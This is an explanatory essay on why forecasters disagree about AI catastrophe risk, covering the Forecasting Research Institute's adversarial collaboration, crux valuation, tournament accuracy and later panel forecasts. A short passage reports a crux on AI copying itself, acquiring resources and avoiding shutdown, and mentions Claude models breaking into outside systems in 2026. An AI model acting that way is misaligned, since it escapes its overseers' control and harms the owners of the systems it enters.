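*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven specialists who were concerned about AI. The specialists were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

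Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
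|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's median estimate fell by a fifth, but not entirely because of the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

Part of the gap came from the definition of existential catastrophe, since an AI could kill most people without causing a million-year collapse. When the Institute asked instead about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The concerned estimate was about 32 times the sceptical one, compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe.

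Alexander's explanation does not fit these results well, because both groups had plenty of time and could summarise each other's arguments. But the Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the results don't show how far apart typical experts and typical forecasters are, or how easily people with moderate views change their minds.

### What a crux is worth

The Institute also asked the participants to find cruxes, mostly questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues measured each question's "value of information", which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their own belief. They also measured its "value of discrimination", which is how much two people should expect the answer to change the gap between their beliefs.

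Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives some crux a 30% chance of happening, and would raise her estimate to 35% if it did. Because her possible later estimates must average out to 20%, she must drop to about 13.6% if it doesn't:

(20% − 0.3 × 35%) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 13.6%

A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives the crux a 10% chance of happening. If it happened, he would raise his estimate to 4%, so to be consistent he must lower it to about 0.7% if it doesn't.

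| | Now | If the crux happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 20% | 35% | 13.6% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 4% | 0.7% |
| Gap | 19 points | 31 points | 12.9 points |

Each forecaster expects the other's estimate to move closer to their own. The concerned forecaster gives the crux a 30% chance, and on that basis she expects her estimate to stay at 20% on average. If the sceptic is right that the crux has only a 10% chance, her estimate should average about 15.7% (0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 13.6%). If she is right, his should average near 1.7%.

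The answer to a question can be expected to bring two camps closer together only if they gave it different probabilities beforehand. The Asterisk essay lists many near-term forecasts that both camps share, but this agreement is less encouraging than it looked, because the outcomes won't, on average, bring their long-run views any closer.

In expectation, the study's best crux for bringing the groups together would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. If each further crux were independent and also closed 5% of the remaining gap, halving the disagreement would take fourteen cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know how independent their questions are.

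The 5% figure partly reflects the choice to measure in percentage points. In the invented example, the gap widens from 19 points to 31 if the crux happens. But the ratio of the concerned forecaster's odds of catastrophe to the sceptic's falls from about 25 to about 13, so the two have moved closer in terms of odds. The gap in points may matter more for deciding how much to spend on precautions, but odds are the better measure of whether the two are learning from the same evidence.

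For at least half the people in each group, the answer to some question was worth at least 5–10% as much as an oracle telling them whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a question of this value. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% thinks an event has a one-in-five chance, and would lower their estimate of the risk to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. So a question can score low even if one answer would cut someone's estimate by three-quarters, because they don't expect that answer and it would leave them far from certain.

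### Different questions for each side

The concerned group preferred cruxes about alignment and alignment research. The sceptics preferred questions about whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies and whether AI would be caught seeking power in harmful ways. Settling one group's questions would therefore often not change the other's views. AI's economic effects in the next few years did not make strong cruxes, and neither did many of the usual measures of its abilities, although people argue about both constantly.

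One crux for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

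The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 showed one skill that an AI would need to copy itself onto other computers and stay there. Those incidents don't settle the question by themselves, because breaking in is only part of the task. The choice of criteria matters too. A reader on LessWrong complained that one of the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria was much harder than the rest for big models that need specialised hardware, and would take a team of human engineers to meet. If an AI failed only that criterion, the concerned group would have less reason to feel reassured.

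Another highly informative question for each group was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. That can be sensible, but it means the members of a group may all be waiting for each other to change their minds first.

### Where the two sides part

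The groups agreed about more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years.

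The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic can therefore expect AI to become highly capable this century and still think humanity will have centuries to deal with it. Some sceptics found even their own low estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance.

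The groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that most large mammals on new continents died out when humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict the future.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about that last difference. One thought it was built into the dispute, because people who expect a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can point to the past. Another replied that this may be true, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. A third noticed that the concerned group had said humanity's survival "requires many things to go right". The sceptics had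 left this out when they summarised the concerned position. Each side therefore thinks the other's view depends on a long chain of events.

People sometimes suspect that the dispute is really about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for progress. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025. They used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI in episodes from 2018 to 2026. They then paired each optimistic argument about extinction with each pessimistic one by a different speaker and looked for the claims at the root of each disagreement.

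| Root of the disagreement about extinction | Share |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 25.7% |
| What is already true | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% |

Most of the small remainder concerned definitions. One pair was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and thinks well-behaved AI systems can protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

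This method finds the disagreements people express, which may not be the underlying ones. Podcast guests often don't mention their values, and the language models had to infer more than 40% of the value judgements in the arguments. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had almost no objections, but they didn't check whether the models had sorted the disagreements correctly. Still, the result agrees with the adversarial collaboration, in which people found over two months that they were really arguing about values.

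Koçak and colleagues suggest that evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts and research can narrow those about causes. But the collaboration found few questions of either kind that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would persuade the other side.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

If argument and cruxes don't settle much, another option is to trust whoever has been right so far. The 2022 tournament made this testable because its 169 participants also answered questions about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with events.

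On AI, both groups had expected too little. The table shows the probability that each had given to what actually happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

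The experts were roughly as doubtful about the Olympiad as Christiano had been in his bet with Yudkowsky, and the superforecasters were much more doubtful.

Each row favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters', by between 2.2 and 3.7 to 1. The four results aren't independent, because better language models raised several of the scores together. Multiplying them gives about 65 to 1, or six bits, which overstates the evidence, so the true figure is between one or two bits and six. Even six bits would support the experts only on how fast AI was improving, not on how dangerous it is.

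The experts' advantage disappeared over the full set of questions, on which superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. One reason may be that superforecasters expect slow change in every field, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

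As in Tetlock's earlier studies, simple rules did well. Individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

### Accurate forecasters disagree about extinction too

The Institute then compared people's accuracy on near-term forecasts with their beliefs about the various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who had forecast well were about as worried as those who had forecast badly.

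The most accurate quarter of the participants did not have noticeably different views about extinction from the least accurate quarter. This matters more than the misses on AI, because much of the public argument assumes that accuracy and views about extinction are linked. People who fear AI cite the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad as a reason to ignore their low estimates of extinction, while sceptics cite the superforecasters' excellent records as a reason to accept them. If either argument worked well, the views of the two groups should have differed noticeably.

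The result is weaker than it sounds, though. The accuracy scores covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so we can't tell from them whether the people who were right about AI in particular are more worried about it. Many of the questions were also too easy to separate good forecasters from average ones, since they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or numbers that hardly change.

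Chance can also hide a real relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the differences in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as only about 0.15, so the Institute might have missed it. Near-term accuracy hasn't yet shown whom to trust, but it may still do so.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. These results will cover eight years instead of three, so they should better show who understands AI's direction, though they will still be about events seventy years before 2100.

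### Who expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of AI progress with forecasts from 2025. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who assumed that the company heads' six-month predictions would take six to eighteen months to come true would have done well.

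He includes his own mistakes. In an August 2025 survey, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most respondents. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

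The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an open problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

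He traces his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the old one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At low scores they tend to grow by a constant factor, so a model that goes from 2% to 4% has made the same kind of advance as one that goes from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected for both.

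Todd's comparison has a bias that will shrink with time. He wrote it in October 2026, and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. If a score or revenue figure only goes up, people can see in October that a forecast was too low, but they can't tell until January that it was too high. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out to be too high.

Not everyone underestimated AI, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in another survey the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Most of the other benchmark forecasts were also fairly close, but on one test of hacking skills AI beat the median forecast by 20 points. Nearly everybody, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth so far. The errors were about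 what AI can do, and the adversarial collaboration had found that answering such questions would do little to narrow the disagreement about extinction.

### Did forecasters change their minds?

The Institute now runs LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

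The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* follows the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, which makes sense if they had been further off. On some questions, they now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

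About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. They weren't necessarily being stubborn. Unlike Tetlock's experts, the panel hadn't said beforehand what each outcome would mean, so nobody can tell whether a rise of 0.2 is too small.

The panel's forecasts are less useful for judging whether people now think AI is more dangerous. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table takes the experts' median forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and their overall forecasts from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

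| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a similar catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100. The newer estimate is lower, even though AI kept beating experts' forecasts in the four years between, but it came from different people answering a slightly different question. The fall may therefore reflect only who was asked. To find out whether anyone changed their mind, the Institute would have to ask the same people the same risk question twice, as it did with the question about importance.

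The forecasts for slow and rapid progress show how much a surprise about AI's abilities should change someone's estimate of catastrophe. Suppose someone accepts the experts' figures for 2100 and considers only those two possibilities. If recent results lead them to raise the probability they give to rapid progress from 20% to 40%, their estimate of catastrophe should rise from 3.6% to 5.2%, which is a real increase but not enough to move a sceptic into the concerned group.

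The panel's estimate of the chance of rapid progress is also harder to determine than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report on the panel gave a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030. But the Institute had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI most closely matched that scenario, and their average answer was 23%. Comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it changed the wording after readers objected.

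The Institute has also begun asking AI models for forecasts. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than double the human experts' 5%. The Institute takes the models seriously partly because AI matched superforecasters on the Institute's own forecasting benchmark in July. But that benchmark measures accuracy about the near future, which in the 2022 tournament had no visible connection with how likely participants thought extinction was.

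AI forecasters may be more useful for finding cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues needed weeks of people's time to value a limited set of questions, while a model can go through thousands. But each valuation depends on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if METR found an AI that could copy itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists whether AI can make such forecasts well as one of the field's remaining problems.
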